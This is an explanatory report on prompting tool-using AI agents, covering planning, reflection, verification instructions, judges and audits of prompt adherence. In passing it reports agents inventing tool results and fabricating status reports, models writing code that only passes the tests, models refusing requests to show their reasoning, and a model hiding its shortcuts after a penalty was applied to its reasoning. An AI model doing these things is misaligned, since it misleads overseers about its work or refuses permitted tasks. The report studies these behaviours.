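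| Choose the right tool | 60.0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 60.0 |
| Call it with the right arguments | 89.2 | 82.9 | 16.2 | 86.5 |
| Write a plan | 20.0 | 60.0 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Work out what a plan's steps would change | 27.3 | 63.6 | 81.8 | 96.4 |
| Revise a plan after an unexpected event | 34.6 | 50.9 | 81.8 | 63.6 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 89.1 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 89.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 81.8 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
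| HotpotQA (questions of fact) | 29.1 | 30.9 | 43.6 | 30.9 |

The two reasoning models did much better at planning, but not every model trained to reason did. QwQ-32B-Preview and GLM-Zero, both early reasoning models, wrote correct plans in 19% and 0% of cases.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are better at using tools, but the evidence is weak. Ordinary and reasoning models were about equally good at recognising the need for a tool and choosing one. The ordinary models did better only at making the calls, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched them there. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking both scored 16.2%, and neither score changed after up to five rounds of Reflexion. These identical, unchanging scores suggest a specific fault, perhaps in how the harness handled the two models' output.

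Zhou and colleagues trace the low scores to the model inventing data when a real result was not available. In other tasks, reasoning models sometimes wrote several future actions at once and made up the result of each. Reasoning models therefore seem to need ReAct's cut-off before each observation as much as older models did.

A second experiment tested whether the written thoughts in ReAct still helped. The table shows success rates with thoughts and then without them.

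| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 → 76.4 | 70.9 → 78.2 | 27.3 → 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 → 83.6 | 70.9 → 87.3 | 30.9 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 → 80.0 | 78.2 → 70.9 | 43.6 → 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.1 → 94.5 | 76.4 → 89.1 | 30.9 → 43.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without thoughts on all three tasks, completing 125 of 165 items instead of 108. The gain is probably real, since it is about twice its standard error. DeepSeek-R1 did worse without thoughts, falling from 113 items to 105, but that difference could easily be chance. On WebShop, three of the four models did better without thoughts, whereas PaLM had gained ten points from them in 2022.

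Worked examples were harder to remove without hurting performance. When Zhou and colleagues took them out of the ALFWorld prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 89% to 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 95% to 60%. The reasoning models lost less, but DeepSeek-R1 still fell by 20 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 18, probably because the examples had also shown which commands the game accepts.

With Reflexion, the stronger reasoning models came close to their best scores after one or two rounds, while ordinary models often needed four or five. But these reasoning models were slower, with DeepSeek-R1 taking about six times as long per task as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

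### Over-verification

By mid-2026 AI companies had begun to advise against some of the instructions they once recommended. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic advises deleting requests for a final verification step and phrases such as "double-check your answer". The model already checks its work, so these instructions lead to excessive checking, which Anthropic calls over-verification. It reports that removing them saves tokens with no loss in quality.

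The advice extends to the harness. Anthropic recommends removing older code that adds a separate verification step, and its sample prompt tells the model not to use subagents to check its own work. (A subagent is another run of a model, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task.)

Extra checks can raise token use disproportionately, because the harness resends the whole record on every pass and the record is longest at the end of a run. With a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens added at each step, the formula for a ReAct harness gives 280,000 input tokens for 16 passes. If the model then makes four more passes to recheck finished work, the total rises to 390,000, an increase of 39% in tokens for 25% more passes.

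One reason the second check finds so little is that the remaining errors are the ones the model missed in its own check, so it will probably miss most of them again when it rereads the same record. In the break-even calculation for self-review, the share of errors detected therefore falls, while the risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one remains. Anthropic reports no harm to quality from the extra checks, which suggests that Claude Opus 5 seldom makes such changes.

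OpenAI found a similar habit in GPT-6 Astra, which may run broader tests than necessary on small coding tasks. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* therefore advises matching testing to the size of the change. The sample prompt still requires the model to complete the necessary checks, but once those pass, it should test further only if there is a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern.

Developers can also control some of this behaviour directly through a Claude model's effort level, which governs how much it thinks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the main control for that model, whose thinking is always on, and says the advice for Claude Opus 5 is still a reasonable starting point. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 matches or beats Claude Opus 5 at high effort on Anthropic's coding and knowledge-work tests. A prompt's wording can have less influence than the effort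 level. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI gained from shorter prompts

Anthropic applied its own advice to Claude Code, its coding agent. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), it reports that it cut the agent's system prompt by more than 80% for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and found "no measurable loss" on its own coding tests.

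One of the deleted passages told the model to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and not to create planning documents unless the user asked for them. Older models wrote many incorrect comments without such rules, so Anthropic accepted that the rules would sometimes be wrong. The rules could also contradict a user's request or another instruction file, leaving the model to work out which to follow. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code.

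Anthropic moved much of the other material out of the system prompt. Instructions for verification and code review went into skills, which are instruction files that the agent loads when a task needs them. Advice on using a tool went into that tool's description, and Anthropic removed the repeated version from the system prompt. The 80% figure therefore applies only to the system prompt, and the total amount of instruction available to the agent fell by less.

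Anthropic also stopped giving examples of tool use, because they limited the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. Its to-do tool instead has an argument with three permitted values (pending, in progress and completed), which show the model how to use the tool. Yet Anthropic's general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. Both pieces of advice can be right if examples help more with the form of an answer than with choosing what to do, but Anthropic publishes no test that separates these effects.

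An outside check supports the account of what Anthropic changed. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* examines captured prompts that Claude Code sends to different models. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on and 514 (81% fewer) with it off. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still received a full prompt of 2,094 words, including the rule against comments. A release note reproduced by claudekit also describes the lean prompt as the default except on Haiku, Sonnet and older Opus models. Anthropic thus kept the longer prompt for models it judged to need more guidance.

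OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests. They also cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional and tells developers to test the change on their own tasks.

Part of the token saving may come simply from resending a shorter prompt on each pass. In the 20-pass run above, cutting the fixed prompt from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 would lower the total from 390,000 to 230,000, a drop of 41%, even if the model behaved as before. A saving of that size therefore doesn't show that the model had been wasting effort. Resending fewer tokens can't by itself explain the higher scores, though. Perhaps the shorter prompts contained fewer conflicts, or fewer irrelevant instructions for the model to follow.

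Neither company's result isolates the effect of instructions to check work. OpenAI recommends removing repeated instructions and examples, simplifying tool descriptions and offering only relevant tools, but its sample prompt for GPT-5.6 still includes an instruction to run relevant validation after making a change. The GPT-5.6 results support shorter prompts in general, but provide little evidence about whether "check your work" was among the lines that did harm.

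Anthropic's finding of "no measurable loss" also depends on what its tests could measure. Anthropic doesn't name the tests, give their size or report the scores. If a coding test had 500 tasks and the agent passed 80% of them, a single comparison of two prompts would have trouble detecting a change smaller than about five percentage points. Tests that grade only whether a program works would miss badly written comments or unwanted documents, which some of the deleted rules were meant to prevent.

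### Requests for written reasoning

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 may refuse a template that demands their reasoning in a fixed format. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that an instruction to echo, transcribe or explain the model's internal reasoning in its response can trigger a refusal. A developer can configure the system to pass refused requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This keeps the agent running, but an instruction meant to make it more careful then leaves the work to an older, less capable model. A harness without such a fallback has to handle a refusal as a separate reason for stopping, since it is neither a tool call nor an answer to the task.

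Anthropic tells developers to search old prompts and skills for instructions to reflect or to show thinking. Such a search would turn up review prompts like those in *MIRROR*, which require a written evaluation and a score after every draft. It is unclear whether Claude would refuse them, because Anthropic gives no refusal rates for particular wordings. According to Product Compass, about 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions go to the older model, but that figure covers all safeguards, including those for cybersecurity and biology.

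Developers can still ask for a summary of the actions taken. A plan can also be a to-do list that the agent keeps through a tool and updates as it works. For the invoice agent, the list might contain the two lookups, the two conversions and the addition. The harness could block a final answer while any item remained open, without asking the model to write out how it arrived at the list.

### Models and tasks that still get instructions to check

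Advice for other models released in the same period points in different directions.

| Model | Developer's advice on planning and checking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Plan before each call, reflect on each result, and verify choices against the user's limits |
| GPT-5.5 | State the desired outcome, and name the tests to run |
| Claude Opus 5 | Delete general instructions to verify or recheck |
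| Claude Fable 5 | On long runs, check the work at set intervals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Match the amount of testing to the change |

The clearest exception is a model with its reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 does no hidden reasoning at its default setting, "none". For this setting, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* brings back the GPT-4.1 planning reminder almost word for word and adds an instruction to make sure tool calls have the correct arguments. OpenAI says the reminder can improve accuracy but gives no figures.

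OpenAI also found that telling GPT-5.1 to verify its outputs helped it follow instructions about tools on longer runs. In its example prompt, before exchanging a product, the model must check that the replacement meets all of the customer's requirements, such as brand and price, and then repeat the item number and price to the customer for confirmation. This is more specific than a request to double-check because it names what to compare. It also gives the customer a chance to catch a mistake that the model missed.

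OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome and leave the steps to the model, because detailed procedures written for older models can make the work mechanical. For coding agents, however, it asks developers to specify the tests they expect, the conditions for accepting the work, and when the agent should delegate or ask for help. Most of these instructions define a finished job or set limits on the agent, and even a model that reasons well can't reliably infer them.

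The guidance for Claude Fable 5 is harder to reconcile with that for Claude Opus 5. For long runs, Anthropic tells developers to explicitly instruct the model to check its work against the specification at regular intervals. It recommends using subagents for these checks because a reviewer with a fresh context tends to do better than a model criticising its own work. Its sample prompt for Claude Opus 5 forbids using subagents this way. The length of the work may explain the difference, since Claude Fable 5 can run for hours or days and an early mistake can spoil much of what follows. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation or compare the two approaches on one model.

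Another instruction for Claude Fable 5 tells the model to compare each claim in a progress report with a tool result from the session, and to say plainly if something is unverified. In Anthropic's testing, this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. This answer-consistency check helped even though the model already plans and reviews its work unprompted. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is evidence against deleting every check from prompts for the strongest models.

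Anthropic does not extend the Claude Opus 5 advice to all its models. Its general guide still recommends ending a prompt with an instruction to check the answer against stated criteria, except for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says this instruction reliably catches errors in coding and maths. Its guides for two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each cover verification on coding tasks as a separate topic. Developers who use several models may therefore need several versions of a prompt, as Claude Code already does.

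### Checking again and running a test

Telling a model to check its work again is different from giving it something to check against, and this difference explains much of the apparent conflict. A model gains no new information by rereading its own draft, but by running a test it can learn that the program crashes on an empty file, which nothing in its record may have revealed.

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, tells users to give the agent a check that it can run, such as a test suite, a build or a screenshot to compare with a design. Without one, Claude stops when the work looks finished, and the user has to find the mistakes. Anthropic lists four ways to apply the check:

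- The user asks in the prompt for Claude to run the check and keep working until it passes.
- The user sets a goal for the session, and a separate evaluator checks after each turn whether the agent has met it.
- A script runs the check whenever the agent tries to stop and blocks it from stopping on a failure. After eight blocks in a row, Claude Code lets the agent stop anyway.
- A fresh model tries to prove the result wrong.

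The script gives the strongest guarantee because it runs whether or not the model follows its instructions. The fresh model gives a weaker one. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even if the work is sound, and that fixing all of them adds needless code. This is the false-alarm problem from the break-even calculation. Anthropic recommends having the reviewer report only faults that affect correctness or a stated requirement.

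For GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly recommends that prompts name the tests for the changed code, the type checks and the builds. If a full test would use too many resources, the model should run a minimal one. If it can't run any, it should say why and describe the next best check. For a slide or web page, it should render the result and look for clipped text or missing content, which may not be visible in the code.

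An incomplete test can still mislead an agent. According to Anthropic's general guide, Claude sometimes focuses too much on passing tests, for instance by writing code that works only for the test cases. The guide's suggested prompt asks for a solution that works for all valid inputs and tells the model to report faulty tests instead of working around them. The prompt thus addresses code tailored to the tests, which the tests themselves can't detect.

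Business agents seldom come with a test suite, but developers can often write a small one. If invoice numbers have a fixed format, a few lines of code could find each one in the user's request and return any that the agent hasn't looked up. That would catch the €138 answer, which left out the second invoice, without a general instruction for the agent to reconsider.

For payments, Anthropic recommends instructions that tell Claude to say a check was done only if a tool result showed it before the action. Anthropic adds that these instructions don't enforce anything, so a person should approve each call to a tool that can move money.

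### Independent tests of verification instructions

Nearly all of this advice comes from the companies that sell the models. They can run far more tests than an outside researcher, but they publish few details. Most of the results also concern coding, where feedback is easy to get. The advice may work less well for a customer-service agent whose tools accept the wrong number of bags without returning an error.

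Product Compass offers some informal outside support for shorter prompts. Claude Fable 5 reviewed the author's 166 instruction files and flagged routine steps such as double-checking and restating the plan. The author judged that deleting them improved the output. In a separate set of small experiments, the same problems were solved by the same method at every effort level, and the extra time at higher levels went into more checking and caveats. But if even the lowest level could solve the problems, there were no errors for the extra checks to fix.

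In two independent ablations from February 2026, verification instructions helped, although neither involved agents that use tools. *PRIME* (2026) used a detailed prompt for algorithmic problems and measured accuracy with and without its verification procedure.

| Model size (parameters) | Full prompt | Without the procedure | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 83.8% | 58.9% | 16.2% → 41.1% |
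| 30 billion | 94.3% | 78.6% | 5.7% → 21.4% |
| 120 billion | 96.4% | 88.3% | 3.6% → 11.7% |

The loss from removing the procedure shrinks from 25 points to 8 as the models grow, partly because the largest model made fewer errors to begin with. *PRIME* presents the smaller loss as a sign that larger models need the procedure less, but removing it multiplied the largest model's errors by more than 3 and the smallest model's by about 2.5.

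The procedure also included an instruction to check each candidate position systematically, which is part of a method for solving the problem and more than a request for a second look. Without that instruction, a model might have skipped steps, as models without a plan did in 2023. The result supports using a specific procedure, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice to delete "double-check your answer".

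*ODAR* (2026) comes closer to testing that kind of instruction. It sends easier questions to a fast agent and harder ones to a slow agent, with a different prompt for each. Removing the self-verification step from the slow agent's prompt lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 96.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 95.4% to 93.8% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Replacing that prompt's structured checking protocol with a general instruction to check the answer lowered MATH accuracy by 1.3 points. The fast agent's prompt includes an instruction to avoid self-correction, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on MATH and 0.7 on BBH. The system thus benefited from opposite instructions for easier and harder questions, though the differences are small enough that some could be chance.

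Both ablations predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they don't show whether a check still helps those models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. If a reflection check cuts an agent's failure rate from 4% to 2%, a developer would need nearly 600 runs of each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

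## 2025 to 2026: Tests of repeated runs and of whether agents follow their prompts

A developer comparing two prompts has to separate the effect of the wording from the variation between runs of the same agent. Yagubyan, whose measures of tool order and arguments started the discussion of reproducibility, recorded how large that variation is when the prompt stays the same.

### Ten runs of the same task

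Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs in all. The tasks included finding a colleague's address and sending an email, adding up the value of a shop's stock, and vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so differences between runs came from the model. Both measures range from 0 to 1, where 1 means all ten runs agreed.

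| Model | Tool order | Arguments | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Agreement averaged 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The agents mostly called tools in the same order but varied the arguments, for instance by using another search phrase or date format. Their final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were the same. Yagubyan therefore advises developers to write automated tests for the tool calls rather than the text.

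When agreement in tool order was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Agreement in arguments had almost no relation to correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. The grading partly explains both findings. To be correct, a run had to call every required tool, so a run that skipped one changed its tool order and failed at the same time. The grading of arguments was loose and often checked only that a value fitted a pattern, such as an email address starting with "alice". Varying a search phrase is harmless under such rules, but giving a conversion tool dollars in one run and pounds in another would not be.

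Agreement was lower on the vague requests, at 0.52 for arguments compared with 0.72 on the clear ones. On a common statistical scale, vagueness and the choice of model each account for about 8% of the variation in arguments. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a request improves reproducibility more than changing the model, but the paper's figures don't support that ranking because they use two different scales. The vague and clear requests were also different tasks, so it is uncertain how much more consistent an agent's runs would be if someone made a vague request clearer.

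Yagubyan also suggests comparing the first two tool calls of a live run with those of a reference run, because 60% of the differences in tool order began there. That share is less striking given that easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and hard ones 3.0, so most calls were among the first two. Still, the comparison needs no answer key, and a harness could use it to flag runs for human review.

Yagubyan used the same five-sentence system prompt throughout. It told the model to be accurate and efficient, call tools only when necessary, and end with a short summary. Yagubyan deliberately left out any planning step or reflection check to avoid steering the models towards one strategy. The study therefore gives a baseline for how much agents vary without a template. Testing whether a template narrows that variation would require a second set of runs with the template added.

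### Judges for plans, tool calls and answers

Comparing runs with each other can't show whether a tool call followed from the plan or whether the answer matched the results. A person can check both by reading the trajectory, but trajectories are long, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the job among several judges with narrow instructions. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and each judge compares two or more of the three.

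Six judges, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, checked 59 trajectories from a research agent that plans, searches the web and reads files. Human experts had already marked 281 errors in them. In the table, "errors found" is the share of the relevant human-marked errors that the judge caught, and "flags confirmed" is the share of the judge's flags that matched a relevant human-marked error. "Agreement" is how often the judge and a person gave the same score on a three-level scale. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha over five runs of the same judge, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

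| Judge | What it looks for | Errors found | Flags confirmed | Agreement | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | A plan with the right steps and no needless ones | 71% | 37% | 70% | 0.63 |
| Plan adherence | Actions that follow the stated plan | 89% | 52% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Tool selection | The best available tool for each step | 97% | 65% | 87% | 0.91 |
| Tool calling | Valid arguments, met preconditions, results read correctly | 97% | 88% | 73% | 0.88 |
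| Logical consistency | Steps grounded in earlier results and instructions | 83% | 76% | 88% | 0.73 |
| Execution efficiency | No redundant steps | 93% | 76% | 36% | 0.93 |

In the invoice example, the dollar slip would be a matter for the tool-calling judge and the forgotten invoice for the plan-adherence judge.

Together, the six judges caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%), while a single judge with general instructions caught 154 (55%). Six judges have more chances than one to notice an error, but they also raise more false alarms. About half of the plan-adherence flags didn't match any error the experts had marked. Jia and colleagues found that some of these flags pointed to real errors the experts had missed, so the actual rate of false alarms is lower, but they don't say by how much.

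The 95% figure also depends on who decides whether a judge has found an error. People decided for the main result. When a language model decided instead, the share of errors counted as found by the tool-calling judge fell from 96.9% to 78.6%, even though the judge's prompt was unchanged.

Efficiency scores were the most repeatable in the table but agreed least with human scores. Jia and colleagues suspect that this judge lowered agents' scores for faults unrelated to efficiency. A judge, like an agent, can apparently repeat the same mistake, so running it twice does not replace comparing its scores with human labels.

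The judges' own prompts considerably affected how many errors they found. Each prompt contained a general definition, a description of the agent and one or two worked examples. The logical-consistency judge found 57.9% of the errors in its area with the definition alone and 83.6% with the full prompt. Detailed criteria also worked better than a general request in reflection checks inside an agent. Unlike those checks, the judge read a finished trajectory, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

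Experts attributed only 14 of the 281 errors to the quality of a plan, compared with 65 to actions that departed from the plan and 128 to tool calls. Some errors were counted in more than one category. For this agent, checking each plan could have caught far fewer errors than checking each tool call.

### High consistency scores for unfinished tasks

A judge's definition of consistency can also leave out most of what a developer cares about. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models in 2,620 conversations with a simulated user, who made a vague first request and two follow-ups. One judge decided whether the agent had resolved each request, and others scored the whole conversation on five aspects of quality, including consistency.

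The main text describes consistency as agreement between the agent's claims and the tool results, but the judge's prompt is narrower. The judge lists the facts that the agent took from tools and looks for later statements that contradict earlier ones. The prompt includes an explicit instruction not to penalise a misread result as long as the agent sticks to the misreading, so an agent that read £80 as £180 and used £180 from then on would get full marks for consistency. An agent that never reuses a fact from a tool automatically gets a consistency score of 1. A separate judge, for correctness, compares the claims with the tool results.

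The table shows five of the nine models. "Quality" is a weighted average of the five aspects.

| Model | Consistency | Quality | Requests resolved | All three resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.924 | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.898 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.899 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.836 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.873 | 0.693 | 55.2% | 24.9% |

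GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score but the second-lowest success rate. It handled 28.3% of first requests without calling any outside tool, far more than the other models, which left it with less to contradict. Across all nine models, the rankings by quality and by requests resolved had a correlation of only 0.23.

In one conversation, a user asked about the features of a Samsung phone, but the tool's list of brands was cut off before Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three of the user's requests and scored 0.925 for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the database was unreliable and described the phone from memory. It resolved all three requests but scored 0.6 for quality. A developer who requires a tool result behind every statement would prefer GPT-5.4-mini's caution, but the two judges' scores can't determine which approach is better.

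Gholami and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the judges and human annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 for whether a request had been resolved and 0.53 for the quality aspects. The success judge also makes mistakes, partly because its instructions tell it to trust the tools. In one case, a time-zone tool didn't account for daylight saving time, the agent corrected the hour, and the judge failed the agent because its answer differed from the tool's.

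*ToolTurns* also shows a model failing to follow a simple output rule. Agents had to deliver each answer by calling a tool named "finish". In 56.1% of its conversations, gpt-oss-120b wrote at least one answer as plain text instead, while no other model did so in more than 0.5%. The model was trained to give answers in harmony's separate channel for them, which may conflict with a template that requires a tool call. The harness treated the plain-text answers as messages to the user and left the requests open. Gholami and colleagues attribute part of the model's low success rate to this. Code that accepted such answers would probably have recovered some of the lost requests.

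### Plans checked against formal rules

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels, assigning traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. The model read each task in plain English. Each task also had a description, hidden from the model, in PDDL, a formal language that states what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A program could use this description to check every step. Ten of the tasks had no solution, for example because the only truck in the destination city was missing.

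In the offline part of the experiment, the model wrote a complete plan or declared the task impossible. In the online part, it acted through tools that either showed the current state or changed it, and the run failed if the model took any action whose preconditions were not met. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose four older models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods were designed for such models. The figures are percentages of the 40 solvable tasks.

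| Method | Tokens per task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: plan only | 1,500 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Offline: step-by-step reasoning | 4,300 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Offline: Plan-and-Solve | 2,900 | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Offline: Self-Refine | 7,100 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Offline: Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
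| Online: ReAct | 25,600 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Online: Reflexion | 28,700 | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Online: ReAct with a critic | 45,100 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

Reasoning first seems to have helped three of the four models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed without it, and failed one that it had solved. None of the gains is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but with 40 tasks and one run of each, a gain would have had to be about 25 points to reach significance. Tree of Thoughts, which generates and scores several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and did worse for three of the models.

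Every model did worse online, where it could act and check the state as it went, than when it had to write a complete plan without feedback. The tasks themselves can't explain the drop, because an online agent could have read the task with four calls, written the same complete plan, carried it out and stopped within the step limit. Instead, the agents committed to one action at a time. The prompt advised them to check the state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. About two-thirds of the online runs on solvable tasks ended with an action that the state did not allow.

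Neither form of reflection reduced these failures. In the critic version, a second call to the same model approved or rejected each action before it ran. The share of forbidden actions stayed almost unchanged, and 15% of runs used up their step limit, compared with 0.6% for plain ReAct, because every rejected proposal counted as a step. The critic read the same record as the agent and had no tools, so it could not check the state either. Reflexion was also tested in a reduced form, in which the agent had no second attempt and wrote lessons only after badly formed calls. Self-Refine could criticise only names and formatting. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the full methods would perform.

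The agents recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs, even though the prompt had told the online agents how to report an impossible task. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs.

Most harnesses would be less strict and return an error, as *τ-bench* does for some of its rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend this kind of gate in code, and add that nobody yet knows whether their agents would have recovered after an error.

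### A chatbot audited against its system prompt

The planning agents mostly ignored an instruction to look when unsure, and an ordinary success rate would not have shown this. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a 2027 conference paper released early in September 2026, Nepal, Soh and colleagues examined a deployed agent's system prompt rule by rule. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. In an earlier randomised trial, people who talked with it ended up less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful, than people who answered nearly the same questions in a written survey.

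The trial had two rounds with different system prompts, so Nepal and colleagues could see which behaviour changed along with the instructions. Two people coded a sample of 200 turns. Language models were tested against those labels and then coded all 17,930 turns from both rounds.

| Subject | First prompt | Second prompt | Behaviour, first → second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Avoid long responses | One or two sentences | Replies of at most two sentences: 24% → 72% |
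| Advice | Offer suggestions | No mention | Turns with advice: 20% → 8% |
| Ending | Fixed script | Fixed script | Sessions with the scripted ending: 97% → 98% |
| Questions | One at a time | No limit | Turns with several questions: 39% → 42% |
| Session length | At least 15 responses from the user | No minimum | Sessions that reached 15 in the first round: 7% |
| Praise | Don't overdo positive feedback | Don't automatically validate everything | Turns with praise or reassurance: 84% → 52% |
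| Challenge | No mention | Ask gently challenging questions | Turns with a challenge: 1.1% → 1.2% |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent kept only rules that an observer could count or check, and none about manner. But it also broke two rules that are easy to count, the limit of one question at a time and the minimum of 15 responses.

The results for praise are the least clear. Praise fell by 32 points under firmer wording, so the wording may have partly worked, but the participants also changed, from students in the first round to a national sample in the second. Even in the second round, the agent praised minimal answers about as often as thoughtful ones. The count includes brief openers such as "Great". Without them, about a third of turns still contained praise.

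The result for challenge doesn't depend on such fine distinctions, because one prompt requested it and the other didn't mention it. Challenge stayed at about 1% with both prompts. The two human coders agreed less on challenge than on any other behaviour (kappa 0.34), though kappa tends to be low for rare events even when coders agree on nearly every turn.

Following a rule did not guarantee a good result. Each day's script told the agent to get a decision from the person, such as a single goal or strategy. The agent pursued this persistently, usually asking again if the person hesitated. Participants who received more of these demands reported more doubt at the end, the only one of 32 such associations to remain significant after statistical correction. The demands may not have caused the doubt, because hesitant people would naturally have drawn more of them.

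The audited agent had no tools, and GPT-4o is an old model without built-in reasoning, so the percentages don't apply to a current tool-using agent. The distinction between kinds of rule probably still applies in part. Instructions to "plan extensively" or "reflect carefully" resemble the rules about manner, because the output doesn't plainly show whether the model complied. In contrast, a harness can reject a call that breaks an instruction to use the currency the lookup returned, whereas the career agent's replies went straight to the user. Even checkable rules need checking, as gpt-oss-120b's answers outside the "finish" tool show.

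The career agent kept to its two-sentence limit in 82% of replies early in a session, but in only 62% after the fifteenth turn. Tool-using agents may also follow their prompts less closely as a session gets longer. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls has more chances to depart from its instructions, although its training may make it better at keeping to a format.

Nepal and colleagues suggest rewriting vague rules so that someone can verify them, for example by allowing at most one phrase of praise per reply. For rules about challenging the user, they would have a second model supply one counterpoint per session and log whether the user received it. They have not tested either change. An invoice agent's prompt could likewise replace "reflect on each result" with an instruction to write down the amount and currency after each lookup, so that code could compare them with the tool result.

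### Reading plans and reflections

The plan or reflection that a prompt requires can influence an agent's actions, but it may not fully report what drove them. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), two small Qwen models never moved a locked file when they wrote their own reasoning, but they moved it in 43 of 114 cases and 41 of 104 when that reasoning was replaced with reasoning written for an unlocked file. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that poker-playing agents sometimes restated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly and still made a decision that contradicted the rule. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites 2025 research in which agents' plans and reasons for using tools could be plausible justifications after the fact. Training can make the text even less informative. Google disclosed in October 2026 that it had accidentally applied a penalty for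 taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an estimate of the effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), based on a small training run outside production. Words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer can therefore use reflection text as a clue to where a run went wrong, but a written claim that a check passed is weak evidence that the model made the check. The tool calls and their results are a better record of what it did.
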